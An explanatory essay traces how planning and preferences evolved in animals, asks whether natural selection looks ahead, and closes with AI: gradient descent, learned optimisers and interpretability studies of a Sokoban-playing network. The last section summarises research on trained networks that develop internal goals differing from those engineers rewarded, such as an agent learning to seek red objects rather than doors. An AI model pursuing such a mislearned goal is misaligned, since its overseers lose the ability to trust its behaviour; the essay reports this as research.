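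Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning probably began with targets that stay still, such as an insect nest that an early mammal found by smell. A route to a nest soon becomes a habit, because the nest is in the same place the next night. A chase never becomes routine, so an animal that can already plan has a reason to keep planning. Long-range vision would then have given an existing ability a new use.

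Direct evidence shows that living mammals represent places ahead of them. Rats often hesitate at a fork in a maze and look one way and then the other. While they do so, cells in the hippocampus that normally fire when the rat is in places further along the possible routes become active. How and when this ability evolved is much less certain, because nobody can record from the brain of an extinct animal and very few studies have compared living groups of animals.

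### From one cue to many

A rat that represents two routes still needs something to make it choose one, and thirst might be enough. A drive such as thirst is an internal state that triggers a fixed set of responses, like searching for water and drinking it. A preference is a stored ranking of outcomes, which an animal can combine with its beliefs about the world to choose among many actions. Someone who prefers tea to coffee can order tea in a café, make it at home or ask a friend to bring some.

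In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny asked how natural selection could have produced beliefs and preferences. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) sets out Sterelny's answer in detail. The answer starts from what Sterelny calls a detection system, in which one cue triggers one response. For example, a cockroach runs when a puff of air reaches the hair cells on its head. This works because such puffs often come from an attacker, such as a striking toad.

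A single cue stops being reliable when other animals exploit it. Fireflies find mates by their flashes, and some predators mimic these flashes and eat the fireflies that come. Animals can reduce this risk by combining several cues. A reed warbler whose nest may contain a cuckoo's egg takes account of the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been nearby.

Animals can also become more flexible in how they respond to what they recognise. An animal that notices a predator might flee, approach it, or go on feeding while keeping watch. If an animal combines many cues and has many possible responses, it has an internal state that tracks the predator without triggering any particular action. Sterelny calls this a decoupled representation and regards it as similar to a belief.

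Sterelny's definition of decoupled representation may be too generous. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that decoupled representations, properly understood, occur throughout the multicellular animals and that the definition fails to capture what is belief-like. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, suggests a stricter test, in which a representation is decoupled if it leads to different behaviour depending on what the animal wants. For example, the sight of a fruit tree might make an overheated animal lie down in its shade and a hungry one climb it. Frogs seem to fail this test, since they use different visual information for catching prey, getting round obstacles and jumping away from looming objects.

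### Why drives might be enough

In his test, Papineau already assumes that animals want different things at different times. Sterelny thought that drives could usually supply these wants, and that his argument about beliefs did not carry over to preferences. A predator can send an animal false signals, but the parts of the animal's own body all depend on its survival and reproduction, so none benefits from misleading the others, and selection should make the signals of thirst or cold clearer over time. A built-in order of priority can settle conflicts between drives. Sterelny asked what an animal would gain from preferences about drinks if it already felt thirst.

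He thought that preferences have advantages, such as coping with new needs and with many possible actions. But he believed that only a few species have them, certainly humans and their close extinct relatives, and that even humans rely on them only in part.

Spurrett replies that signals inside the body can be unclear without being dishonest. Artificial sweeteners, for example, trigger receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. To judge temperature, a person's brain has to combine signals from several kinds of receptor that are spread unevenly over the skin. The nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, the cheeks have about four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. An animal may therefore have to combine cues about its own state, just as a reed warbler combines cues about an egg. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, adds that there is some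 conflict inside the body too, since it contains parasites, and what benefits one of an animal's genes doesn't always benefit the others.

His other reply is stronger, because it applies even if every internal signal is perfect. Suppose an antelope knows exactly how much water it needs. It could walk to a nearby pool where lions drink, go to a safer one an hour away, or eat some juicy leaves and wait. Its thirst doesn't determine which is best, because the options differ in distance, danger and the food they provide.

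A fixed order of priority deals with this badly. The antelope will keep away from the pool until it dies of thirst if avoiding lions always comes first, and will walk past a lion for a mouthful of water if drinking does. Real animals often compromise. For example, a very hungry animal accepts risks that a well-fed one avoids. To do this, an animal must be able to weigh quite different harms and benefits against each other.

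Sterelny might answer that drives can vary in strength, so that extreme thirst outweighs mild fear. Spurrett accepts this and thinks the disagreement is then partly about words, since a drive that represents how strongly an animal is motivated has much of the function he attributes to preferences.

In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett treats a preference as a ranking of the actions available now, given the state of the animal and its surroundings. This is weaker than a ranking of outcomes, because it doesn't require predicting what the actions will lead to. The stored values that can guide an agent across a grid are preferences in this sense. Spurrett uses this to argue that preferences could have evolved before anything like a belief. Computer programs can learn to act well from rewards alone, without a model of their world, and sea slugs can learn from rewards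 although nobody has found evidence that they represent things they aren't currently sensing.

He offers this only as an account of how preferences could have come first. Even if he is right, the argument explains only a better kind of reaction, because an animal that ranks outcomes still has to work out which action leads to the one it likes best.

### Counting reflexes and rules

Evolution could also favour preferences because they reduce how much an animal has to memorise. Schulz (2013), in *The benefits of rule following*, argues that an animal with desires can follow explicit rules about what to do instead of memorising a large set of connections between situations and actions. He adds that this can be an advantage but need not be.

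Suppose an animal eats ten kinds of food and may find any two or more of them together. To have a separate reflex for each combination, it would need 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1, or 1,013, reflexes. If it always ranks the foods in the same order, it needs only a list of ten and the rule "take the available food that is highest on the list". But this doesn't yet favour preferences over drives, because such a list is the kind of fixed priority order Sterelny had in mind.

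The difference appears when the best choice depends on the animal's condition. Suppose its energy, water and salt levels can each be low, medium or high, which makes 3³ = 27 bodily states. It might now need a different list for each state, with 27 × 10 = 270 entries in total. Alternatively, it could store how much energy, water and salt each of the 10 foods contains, which takes 30 numbers, and follow one rule. It multiplies each amount by how badly it needs that substance, adds up the results for each food and takes the food with the highest total.

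| | A reflex for every combination | A list for every bodily state | Contents of each food and one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 foods, 3 needs | 27,351 reflexes | 270 entries | 30 numbers |
| 11 foods, 3 needs | 54,972 reflexes | 297 entries | 33 numbers |
| 10 foods, 4 needs | 82,053 reflexes | 810 entries | 40 numbers |

A new need triples the number of lists, but the rule needs only one more number for each food. The rule is therefore most useful to an animal that has many needs or often discovers new foods. An animal that eats only one kind of leaf would gain nothing from it. The rule also takes more work at the moment of choice than looking at a list, and it works only if the benefits add up. If salty food is harmful without water, for example, the animal needs a more complicated rule.

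This saving is similar to the one that rules with variables bring to a robot's universal plan. It shows that a ranking can take less storage than reflexes, but not that any animal evolved a ranking because storage was limited.

### An economist's reason for utility

Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person likes better. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) argues that evolution would produce utility functions, rather than fix each choice genetically, because an individual with one can adapt quickly to circumstances its ancestors never met.

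Robson considers an animal that repeatedly chooses between two gambles whose odds it doesn't know, such as two patches of berry bushes. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen explains the rule that Robson gives the animal. It alternates between the patches and keeps a running total of how much better one has been than the other. Once the difference passes a set limit, it always chooses the patch that has done better. For example, if the limit is 10 and each visit brings 5 units of utility at the first patch and 3 at the second, the animal settles on the first after six visits to each, when the difference reaches 12.

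The rule involves no beliefs about probabilities. Robson shows that it leads to the best evolutionary result, whatever the odds, if the utility of each outcome reflects how many offspring the animal can expect from it. He also proves that an animal following any rule that succeeds for all possible odds must choose as if it had this utility function. An animal with genetically fixed choices would do well only if the patch that was better for its ancestors was also better in its own lifetime.

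*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) explains why animals want food and not only offspring. Over a very long time, and without foresight, selection has favoured animals that like food, because food helped their ancestors to reproduce. An individual could hardly learn from its own few offspring that food helps it reproduce. But it can see where the food is today, which no inherited response could specify. It therefore makes sense for an animal to inherit what it wants and to find out for itself how to get it.

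Vromen objects that Robson has no evidence that our ancestors faced repeated gambles of this kind, or that they ever competed with creatures whose choices were genetically fixed. The model also assumes a utility function from the start, so it explains why having one is useful but not how it arose. Keeping an accurate running total over many visits also requires a good memory. A simpler animal might stay with a patch after a satisfying visit and switch after a disappointing one, but it could then keep switching forever.

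These objections don't affect the mathematics, but they mean that Robson has only identified a benefit that a utility function would bring under certain conditions, much as Schulz did for rules. Neither argument can establish whether those conditions existed when preferences evolved, which is a historical question.

### Rankings in living brains

There is better evidence that animals alive today rank their options. Spurrett describes an experiment by Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover in which rats chose between sugar solution and rewarding electrical stimulation of part of the brain. Sometimes the experimenters offered both rewards together as a single option. The rats took account of what they would give up with each choice, which suggests that they compared the two different rewards on a common scale.

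Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher had monkeys choose between targets by looking at them, and rewarded the monkeys with juice. Before a monkey moved its eyes, the activity of neurons linked to each target varied with how much reward the monkey could expect from looking there. Later studies found that some activity in the human brain varies similarly with the value of money, food and social reputation.

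Bees, crabs and octopuses can also learn from rewards, and Spurrett takes this as a sign that they have preferences in his sense. He may well be right, but whether such learning counts as ranking depends on how the terms are defined. Learning from a reward only requires an animal to become more likely to repeat what it did, so it is weaker evidence of preferences than the rats' choices between sugar and stimulation.

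### Knowledge that serves only one action

Papineau doubts that a sharp line separates preferences from drives. Sterelny thought that only preferences let an animal acquire new wants, but many birds and mammals that regularly pass a landmark on their way to food come to value the landmark too, and will learn other actions that bring them there. Sterelny also pointed to sparrows that respond to hunger and fear at once by calling others to join them at a risky feeding place. Papineau thinks any animal could respond to two motives at once when they don't require incompatible actions.

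In his view, people can want more things than seagulls because they can represent more things, and the difference in motivation is one of degree. He sees a more important difference in how animals store knowledge of causes. A rat that has learned that pressing a lever brings food may store this knowledge only as a tendency to press the lever when hungry. If so, it can't use the knowledge in any other way. A person who knows what the lever does could also put a brick on it, ask someone else to press it, or jam it to keep the food from a rival.

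Papineau suspects that most animals store most of their causal knowledge as such tendencies. These animals can still join several tendencies, so that one action leads to the occasion for the next, but they can't use a fact they learned while looking for food in a quite different action. The tests in which rats press less for food they no longer want don't rule this out, because a tendency to press only when the food is attractive would produce the same result.

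If Papineau is right, an animal gains more from ranking outcomes when it can use its knowledge of causes more freely. An animal with only a few fixed ways of getting food can use a detailed ranking of foods only to choose among those ways. If it can apply its knowledge to any goal, a single preference can lead it to actions that neither it nor its ancestors have tried. Papineau leaves open whether this ability evolved in several groups of animals or only in our recent ancestors.

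## Does natural selection itself look ahead?

Biologists usually describe natural selection as blind, even though it has produced animals that compare routes before they set out. A variant spreads because it helps its carriers now, not because of an advantage it would bring in a thousand generations.

*Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) quotes the philosopher Richard Burian's definition of selection as differential reproduction that results from differences in design. By this definition, hares that leave more young because longer legs helped them escape from foxes are favoured by selection, while hares that leave more because a storm missed their valley are just lucky. Both outcomes depend only on what has already happened.

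### Hills and valleys

Biologists often picture selection as a climb through a fitness landscape. Each point is a possible genotype, an organism's full set of genes, and its height is the expected number of offspring for an organism with that genotype. Mutations move offspring a small step away from their parents, and selection favours those that end up higher. The population therefore climbs much like a walker in fog and can get stuck on a foothill.

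This may have happened in a long-running laboratory experiment with *E. coli*. Mutations usually help less as bacteria become fitter, so the least fit populations should improve fastest. One population, Ara+1, had the lowest fitness but improved the least between generations 40,000 and 60,000. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* infers that it had in some sense got stuck.

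A drawn landscape can mislead because it has only two horizontal directions. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million letters, and each could change to any of three others, so a genotype has nearly 14 million neighbours one letter away. A genotype that appears to be on a peak in the drawing may therefore have a way up in a direction the drawing leaves out.

The traits that selection favours can also change as a population adapts. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, describe this in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Cells that form a mat on the surface of a still liquid create conditions that favour cells that don't form mats. The non-mat-forming cells then use up the oxygen below, which favours mat-formers again.

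A population can sometimes cross a valley by drift, which is change in how common a variant is through luck alone. Suppose one mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent, but a second one on top of it would raise fitness well above the original level. By a standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, the chance that a single new mutation spreads through a population of N bacteria is about

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

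where s is its effect on fitness, here −0.01. With 100 bacteria the chance is about 1 in 316, compared with 1 in 100 for a mutation that has no effect. With 1,000 bacteria it is about 1 in 24 billion. Drift can therefore carry a small population through a shallow valley, but hardly ever a large one. A large population may still get across if one of the few carriers of the first mutation acquires the second before its line dies out.

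Sometimes a population can leave a small fitness peak without becoming less fit. Many genotypes produce the same phenotype, meaning the same body and behaviour. *Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) describes a neutral network as all the genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by mutations that don't change it. A population can drift through such a network until a better phenotype is only one mutation away. It gets there without any information about what lies ahead, like a bacterium that tumbles off a small peak.

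### Trying things out and predicting them

The online essay *Optimisation* distinguishes two ways something can become good at achieving a result. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because cells that happen to have a protective mutation survive and multiply. A hacker gets into a secure computer because he predicts which approach will work. Selection can favour a solution only once it exists and works, whereas the hacker can reject a hundred approaches without trying them.

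The essay argues that products of selection tend to work poorly outside the conditions that shaped them, while a predictor can cope with new conditions as far as its model covers them. It adds that people may underrate a product of selection because they see no one thinking about it, even though it may be the result of a huge number of trials.

Many planners consider several options and keep the best, so some readers replied that prediction is itself a kind of selection. But the options a planner discards exist only in its model, whereas in natural selection real organisms die or fail to breed. A dog breeder combines the two processes by selecting among real puppies with an idea of what their offspring will be like.

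### The taste for sugar

Our ancestors often went short of calories, so those who liked sweet food tended to do better. LessWrong's *adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds maximised fitness today, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. They don't, which is why many evolutionary psychologists say that organisms carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness. Similarly, sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but contraception lets people satisfy it without having any.

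The taste for sugar is still an adaptation even where it does harm. As Symons explains, calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about its design and why it spread in the past, so counting how many children sweet-toothed people have now can't settle whether their taste for sugar is an adaptation.

A doctor can convince a man that sugar is ruining his health, and doughnuts will taste as good to him as before. He may stop eating them, but only because he also wants to be healthy. Saying that a man who eats doughnuts is maximising his fitness with outdated expectations, as if famine might come next month, therefore stretches the word "expectation" too far.

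Biologists still find it useful to talk as if animals were pursuing fitness. Okasha gives the example of female rats that kill their malformed young. Biologists may say that a mother knows these young won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. This description predicts her behaviour well in the conditions where it evolved. It would probably fail if a laboratory began to rear malformed young successfully, because she would presumably keep killing them.

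### Circuits that became easier to change

Even without foresight, selection might leave a population better prepared for some futures than for others. Biologists call the ability to produce useful heritable variation evolvability. Wagner (2022) noted that people had speculated for decades about whether selection could improve evolvability, with little experimental evidence.

Parter and colleagues studied the question in computer simulations. They evolved populations of 5,000 small logic circuits for 100,000 generations. Each circuit had four on-off inputs and one output. One goal was to turn the output on if exactly one of the first two inputs was on, or exactly one of the last two. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gave the right output. Fitter circuits left more descendants, with random mutations.

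Some populations had the same goal throughout, while for others part of the goal changed every 20 generations. For example, "exactly one of the first two inputs" might become "both or neither of the first two inputs", while the rest of the goal stayed the same.

Within a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could often meet a returning goal in a single generation, usually through one or two mutations. A population that had evolved under only one goal took about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations to meet a new one. The adaptable circuits had evolved a few places in the genome where a mutation changed what one part of the circuit did, with little effect on the other parts.

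This could have been mere memory of past goals, so Parter and colleagues also set goals that no population had faced. They mixed the two kinds of circuit in equal numbers and let them compete. Descendants of the adaptable circuits took over in about 75 per cent of runs when the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, and in about 70 per cent when one of the parts was new. In similar simulations with RNA molecules, where the goal was a folded shape, the figure was 68 per cent for new combinations, but there was no clear advantage when a part was new.

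*How evolution learns to generalise* likens evolvability to the way a learning system copes with cases it has not seen. The comparison is a good one, and evolvability has the same limit as learning from examples, since Parter and colleagues found that each kind of circuit was equally likely to do better on randomly chosen goals. Adaptable circuits also usually contained more components than they needed. When the goal stopped changing and smaller circuits had even a slight advantage, most of their adaptability disappeared within a few tens of generations.

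### A three-year experiment with bacteria

Barnett and colleagues looked for evolvability in living bacteria by making lineages of *P. fluorescens* switch repeatedly between forming mats and not forming them. A lineage of mat-formers had six days to produce a mutant that did not form mats. One colony of such mutants then started a new culture, which had three days to produce mat-formers again. Because every culture began from one colony, no cells of the other type carried over from the previous one. A lineage that failed to produce the required type died out, and a randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced it.

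The four groups of eight lineages fared very differently. One group died out. In two others, lineages with a damaged DNA-repair gene took over, and their mutation rates were 300 and 350 times as high as before. A higher mutation rate makes both useful and harmful mutations more frequent. In the last group, the general mutation rate stayed the same, but the rate at one place in the genome rose enormously.

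That group went through 80 rounds of switching. Barnett and colleagues identified 548 mutations in 84 genes, but a single gene came to account for 306 of the 520 switches they traced. Its protein breaks down a chemical signal that makes cells produce cellulose, which the mat is made of. Disabling the gene therefore turns cells into mat-formers, and restoring it turns them back.

Most of the switches in this gene came from gaining or losing copies of the seven-letter sequence GGTGCCC, which worked as follows:

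1. When a cell copies its DNA, the two strands can slip out of line and add a second GGTGCCC next to the first.
2. Cells read genes three letters at a time. Seven is not a multiple of three, so the extra letters garble everything after them and the cell makes no working protein.
3. A later slip can remove the extra copy, and the gene works again.
4. Strands slip more easily where a sequence repeats, so the mutation that disables the gene also makes it easier to restore.

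With five extra copies, such mutations occurred in the gene about 10,000 times as often as they had originally. As these switches became common, the share of lineages that died out in each round fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

Mutations did not need a future benefit to spread. Before the repeats became common, other mutations had disabled and restored the gene many times. Several restored it by increasing its transcription, so the cell made more of the working copies from which it builds the protein. By the end of this series, transcription was 30 times its original level, which also made the DNA more likely to slip. Each mutation spread because it produced the type that current conditions favoured, and the extra slipping was a side effect. Lineages in which this side effect made the next switch easier then outlasted the others.

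In a follow-up, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from one genotype with a single extra copy. They made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed to switch back the next day. The survivors came from lineages that had gained copies instead. After ten switches, the lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

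The mechanism is well documented, but it arose in only one of four groups. The follow-up does not show how often it would arise again, because all 32 lineages inherited the first steps. Barnett and colleagues also call their conditions contrived and think such strict selection among lineages is probably rare in nature, though disease-causing bacteria face something like it when they have to keep evading a host's immune system. Many of these bacteria have similar repeats in their genes.

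### Preparation without prediction

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release about the experiment, *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, presents the results as a challenge to the view that evolution has no foresight. Barnett and colleagues are more careful, calling selection a blind process and writing only that mutation "appears to anticipate" environmental change.

The more careful description is right, because selection among lineages also works by trial and error. The rapidly mutating region spread because it had already helped lineages survive earlier switches. It suits the next switch only if that switch resembles the earlier ones, just as bacteria that prepare for low oxygen when they warm up depend on warmth and low oxygen still occurring together. If the environment stopped changing permanently, the region would presumably keep producing cells of the wrong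 type. Barnett and colleagues did not test this, but it fits what happened to the simulated circuits under a fixed goal.

Some kinds of readiness depend less on the past. Switching early gave the bacteria more time to acquire other useful mutations, so 21 per cent of the switches from mat-forming that used the repeats came with a further mutation, compared with 6 per cent of the other switches. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers selected strongly for yellow fluorescent proteins and then for a new colour. The strongly selected proteins folded more reliably, so they could tolerate more mutations, and they evolved the new colour faster. Reliable folding helps with many possible changes, without any prediction of which one will come.

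### Do evolutionary trends have goals?

McShea (2023) argues in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* that most of the large trends biologists have proposed, such as the increase in body size over the history of life, would count as goal-directed to some degree if they really occurred. He reasons that they show plasticity and persistence, as a bacterium climbing a gradient does, and that a lineage's surroundings guide it as the gradient guides the bacterium. He does not think that anything intends these trends or that they are inevitable.

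His main example is the white-throated rail of Madagascar. More than 130,000 years ago, some of these birds reached the island of Aldabra, which probably had no predators. Flying was no longer much use and risked carrying them out to sea, and their descendants became flightless. The sea later covered the island and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar settled it a second time, and their descendants also became flightless.

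McShea also counts some trends as goal-directed even though nothing pushes lineages in a particular direction. Suppose 100 lineages all start at the smallest workable size, which is 1. At each step, half of the lineages at each size grow by 1 and the other half shrink by 1, except that those already at the minimum stay there instead of shrinking. The average size is 1.5 after one step and 1.75 after two, although larger size brings no advantage. McShea calls such a trend goal-directed if selection sets the minimum, for example because smaller birds could not survive, but not if the minimum is a matter of logic, as with the number of limbs, which can't fall below zero.

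This example suggests that persistence is too weak a test of having a goal. If a catastrophe killed all the larger species, the average size would rise again, even though no lineage above the minimum size was more likely to grow than to shrink. McShea also excludes trends due to chance, but admits that chance can be hard to rule out.

A lasting cause can also produce a trend without a goal. Desmond argues in *Natural Selection, Plasticity, and the Rationale for Largest-Scale Trends* that because environments inevitably vary, we should expect a long-term increase in adaptations to variability, such as the ability to develop differently in different conditions. If he is right, the trend has a direction because the same kind of advantage keeps recurring.

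McShea recognises that some readers will reject his account as too permissive because it groups evolution with the marble in the bowl, but he mostly accepts that result. Okasha keeps to the usual view that evolution itself has no goal. Much of this disagreement is about what "goal-directed" means. The rails' repeated loss of flight is goal-directed in the broad sense, as the marble is, but it shows no sign of foresight. Selection favoured the loss of flight while Aldabra was above water, even though working wings might have let the birds escape when the sea rose.

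## Can training that follows a gradient produce AI systems that pursue goals?

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train them by gradient descent, which, like natural selection, works by small improvements and has no foresight. A loss function scores how badly the network is doing, and the training program works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

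w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is one weight, L is the loss and η is a small positive number that sets the step size. Suppose a network has a single weight, which starts at 0, and the loss is (w − 3)². The slope there is −6, so if η is 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The program uses only the slope at the current weight, so it doesn't have to work out beforehand that the best value is 3.

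Training can reward behaviour for results that come much later. In reinforcement learning, a network acts, and the training program makes the actions that led to high total reward more likely. If the reward comes at the end of a game, early moves that led to a win become more likely too. A network that looks thirty moves ahead may score better in the games it is playing now, so training can favour it straight away, even though gradient descent uses no information about what the network will be like after another million adjustments. Training might not produce such a planner if a set of reactions scores just as well, or if no series of small improvements leads to one.

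### When searching beats storing answers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) used theoretical arguments to approach this question when there was little direct evidence. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser by this definition because its designer did all the searching. The paper calls the training procedure the base optimiser, and a trained network that does its own searching a mesa-optimiser.

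Their main argument is about whether training or the network should do the work of finding good behaviour. They measure this work in bits, one for each time it halves the set of candidates. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour, and training can do P bits of work in total. It takes f(x) of these bits to build a network that can do x bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. Training has to spread the rest over all N situations, so each one gets

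(P − f(x)) / N + x

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify the function f. For example, if f(x) is x² and P is 10,000, the best amount of internal search depends heavily on N.

| Number of situations | Bits per situation without internal search | Best amount of internal search | Bits per situation with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

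With two situations, searching adds almost nothing. With a thousand, it makes ten times as much work available for each.

Their second argument is that a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behaviour. The list of turns through one long maze may be longer than a method for solving any maze. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a general maze-solver even if the system was trained on only one maze.

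Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model, and it makes the strong assumption that every situation needs completely different behaviour. Chapman's block-stacking program handled a vast number of arrangements with the same few reactions, because the arrangements had so much in common. Hubinger and colleagues also list conditions that make internal search less likely. One is a simple task, such as noughts and crosses, where simple rules are enough for perfect play. Another is a penalty on running time, which favours answers worked out during training.

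The most serious obstacle is what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent can produce a planner only if there is a path to it along which performance more or less keeps improving. Search procedures are complicated, so a large part of one may have to be in place before it brings any benefit. Hubinger and colleagues expected planners to be easier to reach in networks that can store intermediate results, but they gave no example of a network that had become a planner through training. They thought this would happen mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

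If training does produce a planner, the planner's goal may differ from the one the engineers rewarded. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching the door in each of many mazes, and all the doors are red. It may learn to head for doors or to head for red things, and its training score will be the same either way. A maze with a blue door and a red chair would show which it had learned. Similarly, the human taste for sugar led people to food that helped them reproduce, until their surroundings changed.

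### Skill and consistency without goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether a highly capable system needs goals. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), he compares two players of noughts and crosses. One chooses its moves by minimax, following each possible move to the end of the game and assuming that the opponent will reply as well as possible. The other looks up its moves in a table. Both play perfectly and make the same moves.

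Then someone reverses the rules so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The first player works out its moves from the new rules and still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone. Shah concludes that we attribute a goal to a system to predict what it will do in new circumstances, so skill under the old rules is not enough to show that it has a goal.

The example depends on the first player being able to read the new rules. If its programmer had permanently built in the old winning condition, it would keep planning how to get three in a row, and lose. A system can therefore plan and still fail Shah's test because it can't take on a new goal.

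Shah also criticised an argument from consistency. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps she has her original drink and is three pence poorer. Agents whose preferences are consistent enough to avoid such losses choose as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people inferred that a very intelligent system would pursue a goal, since it would surely avoid them.

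Shah answered that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches at random maximises the function that gives 1 to each twitch it actually makes and 0 to anything else. It would be odd to say that the robot is pursuing a goal, and the function doesn't help predict its next twitch.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but says it lacks a link between consistency and goals. On this view, goal-directedness depends on whether a goal is the simplest explanation of what a system does. The robot's utility function is as long as a list of its twitches, whereas the short description "get to (5,3)" explains every move of an agent crossing the grid.

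AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends the weaker claim that consistency pushes systems towards goals. In training, such a push would depend on what the engineers score. A network scored on how much money it has at the end will do better if it stops paying for trades that return it to where it started, but one scored on how well it imitates a twitching robot will not do better for making that change.

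In 2019 Shah wrote that there were good reasons to expect people to build systems with goals by default, because people have goals of their own and most tasks are easy to state as goals. But he objected to treating goals as a consequence of intelligence alone. He also observed that the reinforcement learning systems of the time mostly repeated what had worked before, and typically did badly outside their training conditions.

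### Inside a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have since looked inside a trained network for the kind of planning that Hubinger and colleagues discussed only in theory. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. Like Bylander's planning problems, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete.

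Arthur Guez and colleagues designed this type of network in 2019 without giving it a model of the game or a procedure for searching through moves. It has three layers, which normally run three times before each move. Each layer keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board and carries them over from one move to the next.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used these numbers to read out the network's plans. They trained a probe, a very simple formula that takes a layer's 32 numbers for one square and predicts which way the next box to leave that square will go, or that no box will leave it. A second probe predicts from which direction the player will next step onto the square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network must already have worked out much of what they predict.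 When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

At the start of a level, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a path took a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. Paths could also change when walls appeared or disappeared, as a planner's route should. These are selected examples, not counts, so they are weaker evidence than the rest of the study.

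A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the numbers. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short route, which the network normally took, or a long one. They changed the network's numbers so that the squares on the short route read "never" and the first square of the long route read as the way to go. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they edited. Random changes of a similar size had this effect in about 30 per cent of cases. In another 200 levels, they tried to redirect a box instead of the player and succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases.

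These levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested the same type of network on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted where boxes would go up to 50 moves ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Changing a box's planned direction changed what the network did with it 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 83 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously ruining the level. Changing the player's planned direction worked only 7 per cent of the time, which suggests that on hard levels the plan consists mainly of box movements.

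Once the researchers stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan. It may have been correcting a bad plan, or it may have recovered the old plan from the numbers for the other squares, since the researchers had edited only those for the current square.

### Time to think

If the network works out its plan step by step, extra time should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five moves at the start of each level, which gave it 15 more runs through its layers. Its plans became steadily better predictors of its later actions. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six such moves raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. Without the extra time, the network failed some levels it could otherwise solve, and in those it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early.

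The network also took extra time without being made to. It sometimes walked in a circle back to where it had started, touching no boxes, even though every move lowered its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles in one set of levels, mostly in the first five moves. The network's plans were worse than usual when a cycle began and improved faster than usual while it lasted. Forcing the network to stand still for six moves removed about three quarters of the early cycles. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained networks that were penalised less for standing still than for walking, and these networks did more of their waiting by standing still.

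The circling therefore seems to help the network plan, but nothing suggests that the network predicts the benefit of waiting. It may have learned to make harmless moves while its plan is unsettled. That would still be a reaction, even though the state of a plan triggers it.

### Planning, search and goals

The two studies differ on how the network reaches its plan. Bush and colleagues think the process strongly resembles a search that works from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network assigns values to competing plans and picks the highest-valued one, but found none. The time the network needed also didn't match the number of positions that the search method A* examined on the same level. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network uses rules of thumb to improve one plan rather than comparing several.

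In either case the network does more than react, because it changes a route before trying it. Unlike the slime mould, it extends and withdraws its paths on an internal copy of the board, much as Craik imagined. But if Taufeeque and colleagues are right, it does not compare whole courses of action, as full planning requires, and it is not clearly a mesa-optimiser.

In Bush and colleagues' study, gradient descent reached a network with a plan by small steps. They saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The copies with the clearest plans also gained most from extra time. This correlation doesn't prove that one caused the other, because many abilities improve together during training.

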